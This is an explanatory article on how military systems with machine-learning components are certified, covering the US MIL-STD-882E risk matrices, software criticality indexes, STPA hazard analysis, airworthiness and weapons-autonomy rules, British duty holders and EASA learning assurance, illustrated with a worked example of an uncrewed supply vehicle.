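# Certifying military systems that use machine learning: risk assessment, formal assurance arguments and change after deployment

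## What it means to certify a military system that learns

Before an armed force puts a new vehicle, aircraft or weapon into service, somebody with authority has to agree that it is safe enough to use. Certification is one step towards that agreement: an approval authority formally acknowledges that a system meets specific requirements. The definition comes from the US Defense Department's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), a research plan for testing autonomous systems. Statute or regulation lies behind many certifications, and a programme without the right ones may be unable to field its system or even to test it. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and the web page for its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* carries the name of an Under Secretary of War.)

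An autonomous system chooses its actions in situations that nobody programmed individually, whereas an automated system gives responses that its designers fixed beforehand. The 2015 strategy, written by a working group that included members from the Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories, describes the software that learns and adapts as the hardest part of an autonomous system to test.

As an invented example, an uncrewed supply vehicle drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A neural network, a program whose internal settings come from training on examples, detects people up to 20 metres ahead. The vehicle brakes half a second after a detection, at 5 m/s² on dry ground and 3 m/s² on wet. A separate radar guard can also brake it. The vehicle meets a person in its path once every ten hours and lasts 5,000 hours, so it will have 500 such encounters.

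The vehicle's stopping distance is easy to calculate and check. The vehicle covers 5 metres during the delay, and its braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 10 metres on dry ground and 16.7 on wet. It therefore needs 15 metres to stop in the dry and 21.7 in the wet, where even a detection at the full 20 metres comes too late. No comparable calculation gives how often the network will detect the person in the first place.

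### From a test report to a signature

Verification produces evidence that a system performs its intended functions and meets the requirements in its specification. Validation produces evidence that it does the job its users need, where they will use it. The working group expressed the difference as two questions: "Did you build the system correctly?" and "Is it the right solution to the problem?" Suppose the specification for the supply vehicle requires it to stop within 22 metres on wet ground, and the vehicle passes verification by stopping in 21.7. It could still hit a person it detected at 20 metres, and validation should reveal this.

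Test and evaluation supplies the measurements for both. It covers the trials and analysis a military uses to measure what a system does, before and after fielding. American programmes distinguish developmental testing, done while engineers are still working on the design, from operational testing, which puts the system into realistic missions.

Some risk remains after all this, and somebody has to accept it. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as wet ground under a vehicle that needs 21.7 metres to stop. A mishap is an event or series of events that results in harm, which in this example is a collision. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and the US military grades that combination on a matrix. Risk acceptance is a named authority's signed decision to field the system with its remaining risk. It is separate from certification because a vehicle can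 meet every requirement and still hit someone.

The developer tests components and then the assembled vehicle, and government testers run their own trials. The programme presents all this evidence to a certification board, and ultimately to the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether an acquisition programme may pass to its next stage. The working group wrote that test results "do not, by themselves, accept operational risk". They also do not amount to certification or permission to operate.

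Certifying a system requires an argument that connects the test results to the decision to approve it. The vehicle may have stopped for a dummy in all 200 tests, but somebody still has to argue that the dummy resembles a soldier in wet camouflage, and that 200 successes are enough for a vehicle that will meet 500 people. An assurance case sets out this reasoning as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

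### What learning takes away from the certifier

A learning-enabled component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written code. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used a similar definition in its *Assured Autonomy* programme and deliberately kept it broad enough to include both image classifiers and control policies learned by trial and error. In the supply vehicle, only the detector is a learning-enabled component, while the brakes and the radar guard are conventionally engineered.

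A certifier can check the brakes against a one-line specification: decelerate at 5 m/s² or more on dry ground. An equivalent line for the detector is much harder to write. "Detect every person" leaves it unclear whether a pair of boots sticking out from under a lorry counts. The US Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If engineers write that the arm shall not contact objects and shall grasp the tool, the two requirements contradict each other, because a tool is an object. They can list the forbidden objects instead, but no list will include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Or they can remove the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, but then the designer has to guess what the arm should do. *Assured Autonomy*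 (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a workshop report that shares its title with DARPA's programme, called the lack of clear requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

In practice, the training examples serve as the specification. Sandeep Neema, then a DARPA programme manager, wrote "Data is the specification!" on a slide for *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), a panel whose slides the University of Maryland's security research laboratory, ARLIS, published. If he is right, anything missing from the data is also missing from the specification, and nobody will find the omission by reading a requirements document.

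Reading the code does not help much either. Under DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, developers trace each requirement to the source code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that this fails for a trained network because the nearest thing to source code is the training process and the resulting weights (the network's numerical settings), and no requirements document specifies either. Borrowing from an earlier aviation study, the paper describes the link between requirements and implementation as having become "statistical rather than deterministic". It adds that some models give different outputs for identical inputs. That is true of models that pick their outputs partly at random, as chatbots commonly do, but a detector with fixed weights will normally give the same answer for the same image.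 The problem with the supply vehicle's detector is that a reviewer can print out every weight and still not know what the detector responds to. The US Defense Department's guidebook gives the example of a vision component that might stop a vehicle at anything in a certain shade of red, whatever its shape, because stop signs are red.

The certifier also loses a useful measure of when to stop testing. Programmers use code coverage, the share of a program's source code that the tests have executed. In a simple neural network, every image passes through the same arithmetic, so testing a single photograph can execute all the code and show almost nothing. On a slide, Neema calls classical notions of coverage "meaningless" for such systems. The tests need to cover the conditions that the vehicle may meet, but there are too many to test them all. The department estimated in 2025 that weather, terrain,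 clutter, adversaries and friendly forces combine into something like billions to trillions of cases. At one trial a minute, day and night, a billion trials would take about 1,900 years.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that a network's accuracy, the share of held-back test images it gets right, can lead to overconfidence, because relying on it means assuming that most future data will resemble the data already collected. That assumption is risky for a military vehicle, since an enemy has every reason to make it false. Accuracy also describes only the network, whereas the certifier needs to know about the vehicle. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that strong benchmark results for one model do not establish that the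 whole system behaves correctly. They also argue that neural coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal activity the tests have set off, meant to improve on accuracy, offers only limited evidence about the safety of the system.

Certifiers of conventional software did not have certainty either. The 2015 working group called it a "misguided assumption" that anyone tests today's software exhaustively. Developers put it through checklists and quality steps that raise confidence without proving anything, and a large hand-written program can also be impossible to analyse thoroughly. Learned components differ from conventional software only in degree, but the difference is large. Experts could base their judgement of conventional software on its specification, readable code and coverage, and a learned component weakens all three.

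How long an approval can remain valid depends on what happens to the model after training. A frozen model's parameters (its weights and other learned settings) do not change in use. A retrained model has been trained again by its developer, usually on new data, and released as a new frozen version. Online learning changes a model's parameters during operation, using data the system encounters there. The supply vehicle leaves the factory with a frozen detector, but its approval holds only for its operating domain, the stated conditions that the approval covers, and dry ground might well be one of them. Topcu and colleagues write that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all".

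### The 2015 diagnosis

The working group published its strategy in May 2015, after a series of workshops on why autonomy was so hard to test. A 2010 Air Force study had already concluded that a lack of suitable verification and validation methods kept all but fairly low levels of autonomy from being certified. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that the autonomous technology then in the field had bypassed formal testing altogether because it was needed quickly in recent wars.

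The group named four lasting challenges. The first is state-space explosion, in which each added condition multiplies the possible situations until nobody can test them all. Unpredictable environments make this worse, especially where other actors respond to what the system does. Emergent behaviour appears when systems interact in ways their designers did not intend. The last is human-machine communication. If testing cannot cover every case, operators have to trust the system to some extent, and it is unclear what that trust should be based on.

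In a list of gaps in current practice, the 2015 strategy describes assurances as "predominately manual, subjective, and often not reusable". The group used "assurances" to mean the arguments for treating a system as safe and secure enough to use. It did not define "manual", "subjective" or "reusable", but the rest of the document makes their meanings fairly clear.

*Manual* means people assemble the argument and check it by reading. If a new trial undermines one premise, somebody has to notice which conclusions depended on it.

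*Subjective* means that whether the evidence is enough depends on who is judging. The group found no established metrics for success and complained that risk is hard to measure objectively. Two competent boards could disagree about whether the same 200 braking trials are enough, and they would have no agreed way to settle it.

*Not reusable* means that the work starts again with each system. If the army mounts the same detector on a heavier truck, much of the evidence about detection may still hold, but the evidence about braking does not. Nobody can safely separate the two unless the original argument stated which conclusions depended on the vehicle. The group added that regulations often only imply an argument, which rests on tradition and on the past failures of similar systems. A really new system may have no similar predecessors.

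This is the considered opinion of practitioners, backed by workshops and a couple of cited papers. It is not a measurement, and the group did not count how many programmes fitted the description. Its remedy took the form of five research goals:

1. Tools for writing requirements that are, where possible, mathematical and open to automatic checking.
2. Design methods that produce evidence at every level, so that less depends on the final tests.
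3. Ways to record and reuse results, from early simulation through to operational testing.
4. Run-time assurance, in which a simpler, trusted mechanism watches an untrusted component and overrides it before it breaks a safety limit. The supply vehicle's radar guard has this role.
5. Reusable assurance arguments, built from earlier evidence.

The fifth goal addresses the diagnosis most directly. Because no single method would be enough, the group wanted research into "formally articulating and verifying that the assurance argument itself is valid", and standard templates for later programmes to adopt. In a formal argument, engineers write the claims and inferences in a logic, so that a computer can check whether the conclusion follows. That would replace some of the manual reading and make the argument easier to reuse. It would do less to reduce subjectivity, because the computer cannot check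 whether the premises are true.

Nearly six years later, at the ARLIS panel of 28 January 2021, Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's operational test office, gave much the same diagnosis. His slide listed current certification methods as "predominantly manual, subjective, specialized". The wording is so close to that of 2015 that he was probably repeating it, so the slide is better evidence of what a senior tester still believed than of any new inquiry. By September 2025 a Pentagon guidebook was recommending that testers use assurance cases to organise their evidence. It also warned that uncertainty and subjective judgements can make it hard to say how much confidence a finished case deserves.

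## How risk assessment works under the US military safety standard

A programme's risk level decides whose signature it needs, and that level comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's *System Safety* standard (2012). The department issued the current version, Change 1, on 27 September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in the conference slides *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that Change 1 mainly wrote the reduction of harm to civilians into the standard. It also updated references and made some general wording contractually binding. None of the changes Hales lists affects the severity, probability or risk tables, which date from 2012.

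The process has eight elements. A programme writes down its approach to safety, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, looks for ways to reduce it, applies them and verifies that they work. The right authority then accepts the remaining risk, and the programme office manages it for the rest of the system's life. Every hazard goes into a tracking system that both the contractor and the government can read. It records the assessments, the measures chosen and the acceptance decisions.

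### From a hazard to a risk level

Engineers look for hazards in the system's hardware, software and interfaces, including those with people, and in its intended use and surroundings. They also draw on accident records and on experience with similar systems. For the supply vehicle, one hazard is that it drives towards a person and does not brake in time.

The engineers then put the mishap in one of four severity categories. Meeting any one of a category's criteria is enough. The criteria include environmental damage, which ranges from irreversible and significant to minimal.

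| Severity category | Injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

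A vehicle that hits someone at 36 km/h could kill them, so the collision's severity category is Catastrophic. The category depends on what the mishap could result in, so the chance that some victims would only be bruised does not lower it.

Probability has six levels, from Frequent down to Eliminated. The mandatory part of the standard describes them in words. Remote, for example, means "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item". It gives a figure only for Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. An appendix gives example figures for the other levels, as guidance. A programme should preferably use representative data on how often a mishap occurs, but if it has none, it can rely on the verbal descriptions.

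Severity and probability together give the risk level. A figure exactly on a boundary belongs to the more probable level.

| Probability level | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 10⁻¹ or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
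| Remote (D) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Below 10⁻⁶ | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Suppose a fatal collision has a probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Over the vehicle's 500 encounters, the lifetime probability is about 5 × 10⁻³, or one in 200. This probability level is Occasional, and a Catastrophic mishap at that level is a High risk. If engineers reduce the probability to 10⁻⁶ per encounter, the lifetime probability falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 2,000. The level is then Remote, and the risk is Serious. The boundary between High and Serious risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter.

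Getting to Medium is far harder, because the lifetime probability would have to fall below one in a million. That means less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter, or fewer than one death in 500 million encounters. A mishap that could kill somebody never reaches Low on this matrix, however improbable it is, so the risk can only go below Medium if the hazard is eliminated.

These results assume that the programme measures exposure by the life of one vehicle. The appendix allows other measures, such as flight hours, miles driven or years of service. The vehicle meets a person once every ten hours, so a collision probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. Measured per hour, the same collision is Improbable and the risk drops from Serious to Medium, although the vehicle is no safer. The programme has to document the definition it uses.

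The standard's verbal descriptions of probability can also lead to a different risk level from its figures. A one-in-200 chance over a vehicle's life hardly fits the description of Occasional, "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". An engineer working from the descriptions might well choose Remote, which gives a risk level of Serious, where the figures give High. The standard has separate descriptions for whole fleets, which can fit the figures better. With 1,000 such vehicles, a probability of 10⁻⁵ per encounter means about five deaths over the life of the fleet, which matches the fleet description of Occasional, "will occur several times". The appendix calls for programmes to define the size of the fleet for this reason.

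### Reducing the risk and signing for the rest

The standard ranks the ways to reduce a risk from most to least effective. The most effective is to design the hazard out, for example by running the vehicle on a fenced track that nobody can walk onto. If that is not feasible, engineers can change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe. Capping the supply vehicle's speed at 9 m/s on wet ground would shorten its stopping distance from 21.7 metres to 18, which is within the detector's range. The third option is engineered features that interrupt a mishap as it develops, such as the radar guard, and the fourth is warning devices, such as a siren. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone where the mishap would be Catastrophic or Critical. Training soldiers to keep clear of the vehicle, however thorough, can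 never reduce the probability to Eliminated.

MIL-STD-882E gives limited guidance on how much mitigation each risk level calls for. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises it for providing "little definition on specific risk-rated mitigation strategies". The paper proposes filling this gap with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems.

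Once the programme has verified that its measures work, someone must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of that person to other rules, which are set out in *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), a US Defense Department instruction on engineering defence systems. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who is the senior acquisition official of a military service or agency, or to the Defense Acquisition Executive, who acts for the whole department. Serious risks go to an official at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks. The department's official list of instructions, *DoW Issuances*, still included this one without amendment in September 2026.

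For the supply vehicle, the signatures would fall as follows:

| Chance of a fatal collision per encounter | Chance over the vehicle's life | Probability level | Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | About 5 × 10⁻³ | Occasional | High | Component acquisition executive |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Remote | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Below 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Below 10⁻⁶ | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |

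A user representative must also formally agree to High and Serious risks. When the army fields the vehicle, the representative is a command or agency that represents the units that will use it and is equal in seniority to the official who accepts the risk. For a trial, the representative is the command responsible for the people exposed to the risk.

A system with a High risk can still enter service. The standard defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, so the matrix determines who must accept a risk but sets no limit on what they may accept. One system may need several acceptances, for example one before a trial with soldiers and another before fielding.

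Organisations can tailor the matrix with formal approval, which changes what the labels mean. The U.S. Air Force's supplement for its Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a test centre, merges the standard's Medium and Low risks into a single Low level, so a hazard that could kill someone can be labelled Low there. A squadron commander or director approves these risks, and the centre reviews them every three years, or sooner if someone modifies the system.

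### The separate route for software

The matrix requires a probability, but the US Defense Department's standard does not try to estimate one for software. Engineers can predict how often a brake line will burst from the record of earlier brake lines. Software usually serves one application and has no comparable history, so the standard calls the probability that a single software function fails "difficult at best" to determine. Engineers instead combine the severity of the mishap with how much control the software has over the hardware. The result is a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most critical.

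| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of a planned intervention to prevent the mishap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
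| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that somebody or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety-relevant hardware and supplies no safety-relevant information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

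The index sets the level of rigor, meaning how much analysis and testing the programme must do. At index 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no further safety analysis or testing. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities published a guide to these tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

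In this table, software is "autonomous" if nothing can intervene before the mishap, whether or not the software chooses its own actions. The hand-written program that fires a car's airbag would probably qualify, since nobody can stop it in time.

The supply vehicle's driving software, including the detector, would be in category 1 without a radar guard and is in category 2 with a guard that can brake in time. Both categories give index 1 for a Catastrophic mishap, so the guard does not reduce the analysis the programme must do on the detector, although it makes a collision less likely.

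This is a problem for a learned component because index 1 adds code analysis to the tasks required at index 2, and code analysis is where a reviewer can learn least about a neural network. The table of tasks lists no alternative for a trained model. If a programme leaves index 1 tasks undone, it must document the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or to prepare a formal assessment so that the component acquisition executive can accept a High risk. On a strict reading, a board that considers the detector's code impossible to analyse properly would have to treat the software's contribution to risk as High, whatever the vehicle's test record.

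Completing the tasks gives the engineers more confidence in the software and a list of the defects they found, but it does not produce a probability. A second appendix, also guidance, suggests assigning each defect a risk level by counting the independent interlocks or human actions that could still prevent it from causing a Catastrophic or Critical mishap. The risk is High if none remain, Serious if one remains, Medium if two remain and Low if three remain.

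If the engineers treat a missed person as a defect, the supply vehicle's risk is Serious, because the radar guard is the only interlock. Even that rating assumes the guard can stop the vehicle in time on wet ground. Each interlock must function to be counted, but the count otherwise ignores how reliable it is. Three interlocks would also reduce the risk from a potentially fatal defect to Low, a level the main matrix never assigns to a Catastrophic mishap.

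### How the Army is adapting the process to AI

The safety office of the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command must certify that equipment is safe for soldiers before the Army releases it to them. In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing for the office, Mutuel judged that the current safety requirements are probably not adapted to systems with AI. The office expects requests to certify systems ranging from those that help people make decisions to those that act by themselves but that people can override.

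The US Army Aviation and Missile Command (AMCOM) has begun to update its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17. The update covers the criteria for severity and for software control, the level of rigor, the handling of defects and how software contributes to the risk of the whole system. Mutuel also identifies safety concerns in a model's development, including whether the training covers the situations that matter for safety, whether testing is independent of training, and what limits to put on pruning, which removes parts of a network to make it smaller. A further aim is to assess the risk from the equipment together with the risk from how soldiers use it, since the two are now assessed largely separately.

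The office uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for the hazard analysis. STPA treats an accident as a control problem, so it can find hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent, such as a soldier's death, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands, what receives them, and what information comes back. In the supply vehicle, the driving software sends commands to the brakes based on the detector's output.

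The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Mutuel lists four ways this can happen:

- Nobody and nothing gives the command when the situation calls for it.
- The command itself causes the hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of sequence.
- A continuous command stops too soon or lasts too long.

One unsafe control action for the supply vehicle is braking too late. On wet ground the vehicle needs 21.7 metres to stop, but the driving software first orders braking when a person is 20 metres ahead. No part has failed, since the detector picked up the person at its full range and the brakes are delivering their specified deceleration of 3 m/s². An analysis that only considered how each part could fail might miss this problem.

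Finally, the analysts work out why the unsafe action might occur, or why the vehicle might carry out a correct command badly. In this example, the driving software may have no information about how slippery the ground is, and so keep the same speed in all weather. This leads to a new requirement that the vehicle always drive slowly enough to stop within 20 metres, and to a test with a dummy on wet ground.

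The office has tried STPA on the Army's future vertical lift work, which includes drones that launch from aircraft. Mutuel reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and generated test cases that cut across several disciplines. This is the office's account, and it does not compare the results with a conventional analysis. Success also depended heavily on who was on the team. Mutuel describes such methods as "not a complete solution". STPA does not supply a probability, so the programme still has to find one, or choose a level from the standard's verbal descriptions, before it can use the risk matrix.

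### The revision that has yet to appear

The US Defense Department has been reconsidering the standard since February 2021, when its standardisation officials decided to set up a joint working group. US law requires federal agencies to use standards from outside government where that is lawful and practical, so the group began by looking for a replacement. Hales reports that the group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth a full evaluation, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022 because, among other faults, it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it.

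In March 2023 the Defense Standardization Council, which oversees such decisions, told the group to ask outside standards bodies whether they could meet the military's needs, and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The group expected the gap analysis to take two or three months. In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported 62 gaps, each with a priority, and six meetings to review them between August and October. They did not list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern software that learns. Mutuel's slides list AI and machine learning as subjects for the next edition, MIL-STD-882F.

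The Air Force, which maintains the standard, would write that edition only if the working group recommended keeping MIL-STD-882E and the council agreed. It would make the changes in stages, with a further edition, MIL-STD-882G, to follow.

There has been little public sign of progress since. In September 2025 the US Defense Department's web page *System Safety Engineering* still listed the update among the group's current work. It described further development of the discipline as "imperative" because of autonomous systems and AI. In June 2026 GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, still gave Change 1 as the latest version. Outside the department, the British standards body BSI published a draft of an international safety standard for complex defence systems, *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025), in September 2025.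 The American group had received a briefing on that standard in 2023. A programme that wants to field a learned detector still has to use software tables from 2012 unless it has approval for a tailored version.

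## Who approves autonomous military systems, and under what rules

A system often needs other approvals besides that of the official who accepts its remaining risk. An aircraft also needs an airworthiness approval. In the United States, a weapon that picks its own targets generally needs the agreement of three of the Pentagon's most senior officials before development and again before fielding. The supply vehicle needs neither approval because it stays on the ground and is unarmed. That would change if the army put the vehicle's detector in a cargo drone or armed the vehicle.

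### Aircraft and the airworthiness criteria

The US military services assess the airworthiness of their aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, against MIL-HDBK-516C, a Defense Department handbook from December 2014. An aircraft is airworthy if it can safely take off, fly and land in a particular configuration and within approved limits. The handbook's criteria cover structures, engines, flight control, system safety and software, among other subjects. Each criterion has a standard and a way of showing that the aircraft meets it, such as analysis, inspection or a test. A programme and its service's airworthiness authority agree which criteria apply to the aircraft.

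The handbook has no separate criteria for trained models, so a learned component has to meet the software criteria. These require the programme to identify the functions that matter for safety, develop their software in a disciplined way and verify it against its requirements. A learned detector does not have a complete set of requirements to verify it against. The programme can try to persuade the authority to accept other evidence, or it can design the aircraft so that the detector's mistakes do no harm.

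Suppose the army's cargo drone uses the detector to look for people on a landing site. If a separate radar must also find the site clear before the drone descends, the authority can base much of its approval on the radar. If the detector alone decides, the authority needs a convincing argument about how often the detector misses someone.

Refuelling in flight leaves less room for a backup. In the US Navy's method, the receiving aircraft pushes a probe into a basket that trails behind the tanker on a hose, and the pilot judges when to close in and when to back away. If an uncrewed aircraft did this with a learned camera system, an airworthiness board would have to decide what evidence could replace a pilot's qualification. It might ask for measurements of the camera system's position error in haze, glare and turbulence, and for a conventional monitor that makes the aircraft back away when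 its speed or alignment goes outside fixed limits. The monitor would need its own source of position data, because otherwise the same camera error could affect both the aircraft's steering and the monitor.

### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the rules for armed systems. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous.

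Before formal development of an autonomous weapon starts, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. This senior review is in addition to the other approvals, so the programme must still assess risk under MIL-STD-882E.

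Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review. The supply vehicle could fall on either side of the line, depending on what the army did with it:

| Version of the supply vehicle | Does the directive apply? | Is a senior review required? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | No | No |
| Gun that fires only at targets an operator has selected | Yes | No |
| Gun that selects and shoots down attacking drones to defend the vehicle, under an operator's supervision | Yes | No |
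| Gun that selects and fires at people | Yes | Yes, before development and before fielding |

The directive's testing requirements apply to all three armed versions. Verification and realistic testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off the engagement or ask an operator for input. The January 2023 directive does not put a figure on sufficient confidence. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for setting research priorities, which include new test methods and minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

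The same under secretary oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for a weapon's non-AI parts. For the AI parts, the matching duty is to write testable requirements for following the department's ethical principles. One of these principles is that an AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within them throughout its life, which is close to requiring an operating domain. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, to a degree that depends on how serious a mistake could be. For a learned detector, a programme could meet part of this requirement by keeping good records of the detector's training data and tests.

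Little is publicly known about the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a department spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The organisation objects that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June 2026. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. This is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. There was no public report of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one known.

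Much of the argument over the revision concerns definitions, because they determine which weapons need a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing ones. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Currently, a programme can treat a gun as semi-autonomous because an operator selects each target, even if a learned system found and recommended the target. A wider definition could bring such software into the review, but it would also give three busy officials far more work.

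### The 2025 testing guidebooks

Neither the handbook nor the directive explains how to test a learned component. The US Defense Department published two guidebooks on this in 2025, one on AI in February and one on autonomous systems in September. Both are non-binding guidance for government test teams.

The US Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, and the dependence of a model's behaviour on its training data. Developers also change these systems often, so a test result may describe a version that no longer exists. An approval authority needs to generalise from particular tests, and these problems make that hard.

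The AI guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and making sure requirements are testable in practice as well as in principle. It also recommends complementing physical testing with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. For the supply vehicle, engineers could prove that the braking software always orders a stop when the detector reports a person. They would still need trials to measure how often the detector misses a person.

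The US Defense Department's autonomy guidebook treats assurance cases as part of the strategy for acquiring and developing a system, so a programme should start building the argument well before the final tests. The guidebook places formal verification in the test strategy and run-time assurance in the way testers carry out their trials. It also covers task-based certification, in which an authority approves a system for particular tasks. The authority might approve the supply vehicle to drive on a fenced road long before approving it for a village street.

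According to the autonomy guidebook, removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. But the AI guidebook does not yet describe the tester's role in risk management and safety engineering in detail. It leaves that to later editions, when the department and its services have expanded their own policies. Testers can therefore find plenty of advice on producing evidence about a learned detector, but much less on using that evidence to determine a risk level.

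### Britain's duty holders and safety cases

In British military aviation, certain commanders, called duty holders, are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. The three levels, from highest to lowest, are the senior duty holder, usually the head of a service; the operating duty holder; and the delivery duty holder, typically the commander of a station or an equivalent force. Britain adopted this arrangement after an inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod aircraft. The Military Aviation Authority, created in 2010, writes the rules and checks that people follow them.

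A British duty holder must make sure that risk to life is both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A risk is as low as reasonably practicable when reducing it further would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The American standard has no equivalent limit. A duty holder who approved a cargo drone without a radar guard would have to explain why fitting one was not reasonably practicable.

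The duty holder relies on an air system safety case, an assurance case that covers the aircraft and how people fly, maintain and support it. British defence safety rules expect the argument to be compelling, comprehensible and valid for a given use in a given environment. This approach accommodates learned components more easily than a fixed list of software tasks does, because the programme may use any evidence that supports the argument. It also depends more on the people who read the argument. A duty holder is a commander and seldom an expert in neural networks, so they need independent advisers who can find the weak points in an argument about training data.

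The Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which it published in November 2024. The policy covers AI systems from planning and data collection to use and disposal, and turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties. Each major defence organisation has a senior officer for responsible AI. The existing safety rules still apply, so a learned component in an aircraft has to satisfy both those and JSP 936. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes the British standard for human control under JSP 936 as "appropriate human oversight". This phrase, like the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves the amount of oversight to be decided for each system.

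### Learning assurance in Europe

The most detailed process for approving learned components comes from civil aviation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls it learning assurance. The aim is to show, with enough confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the model will work on data it has not seen. For the supply vehicle's detector, the main steps would be as follows:

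1. The developers define the operating domain and the detector's requirements, for example which sizes and postures of people it must detect at 20 metres, and in what light and weather.
2. They turn these into requirements for the data, such as how many images they need of people lying down in rain. They check that the data are complete, representative and correctly labelled, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
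3. They train the model, record their choices, and verify that it performs well on unseen images and when an image changes slightly.
4. They convert the model to run on the vehicle's own computer, and verify that the conversion has not changed its behaviour too much.
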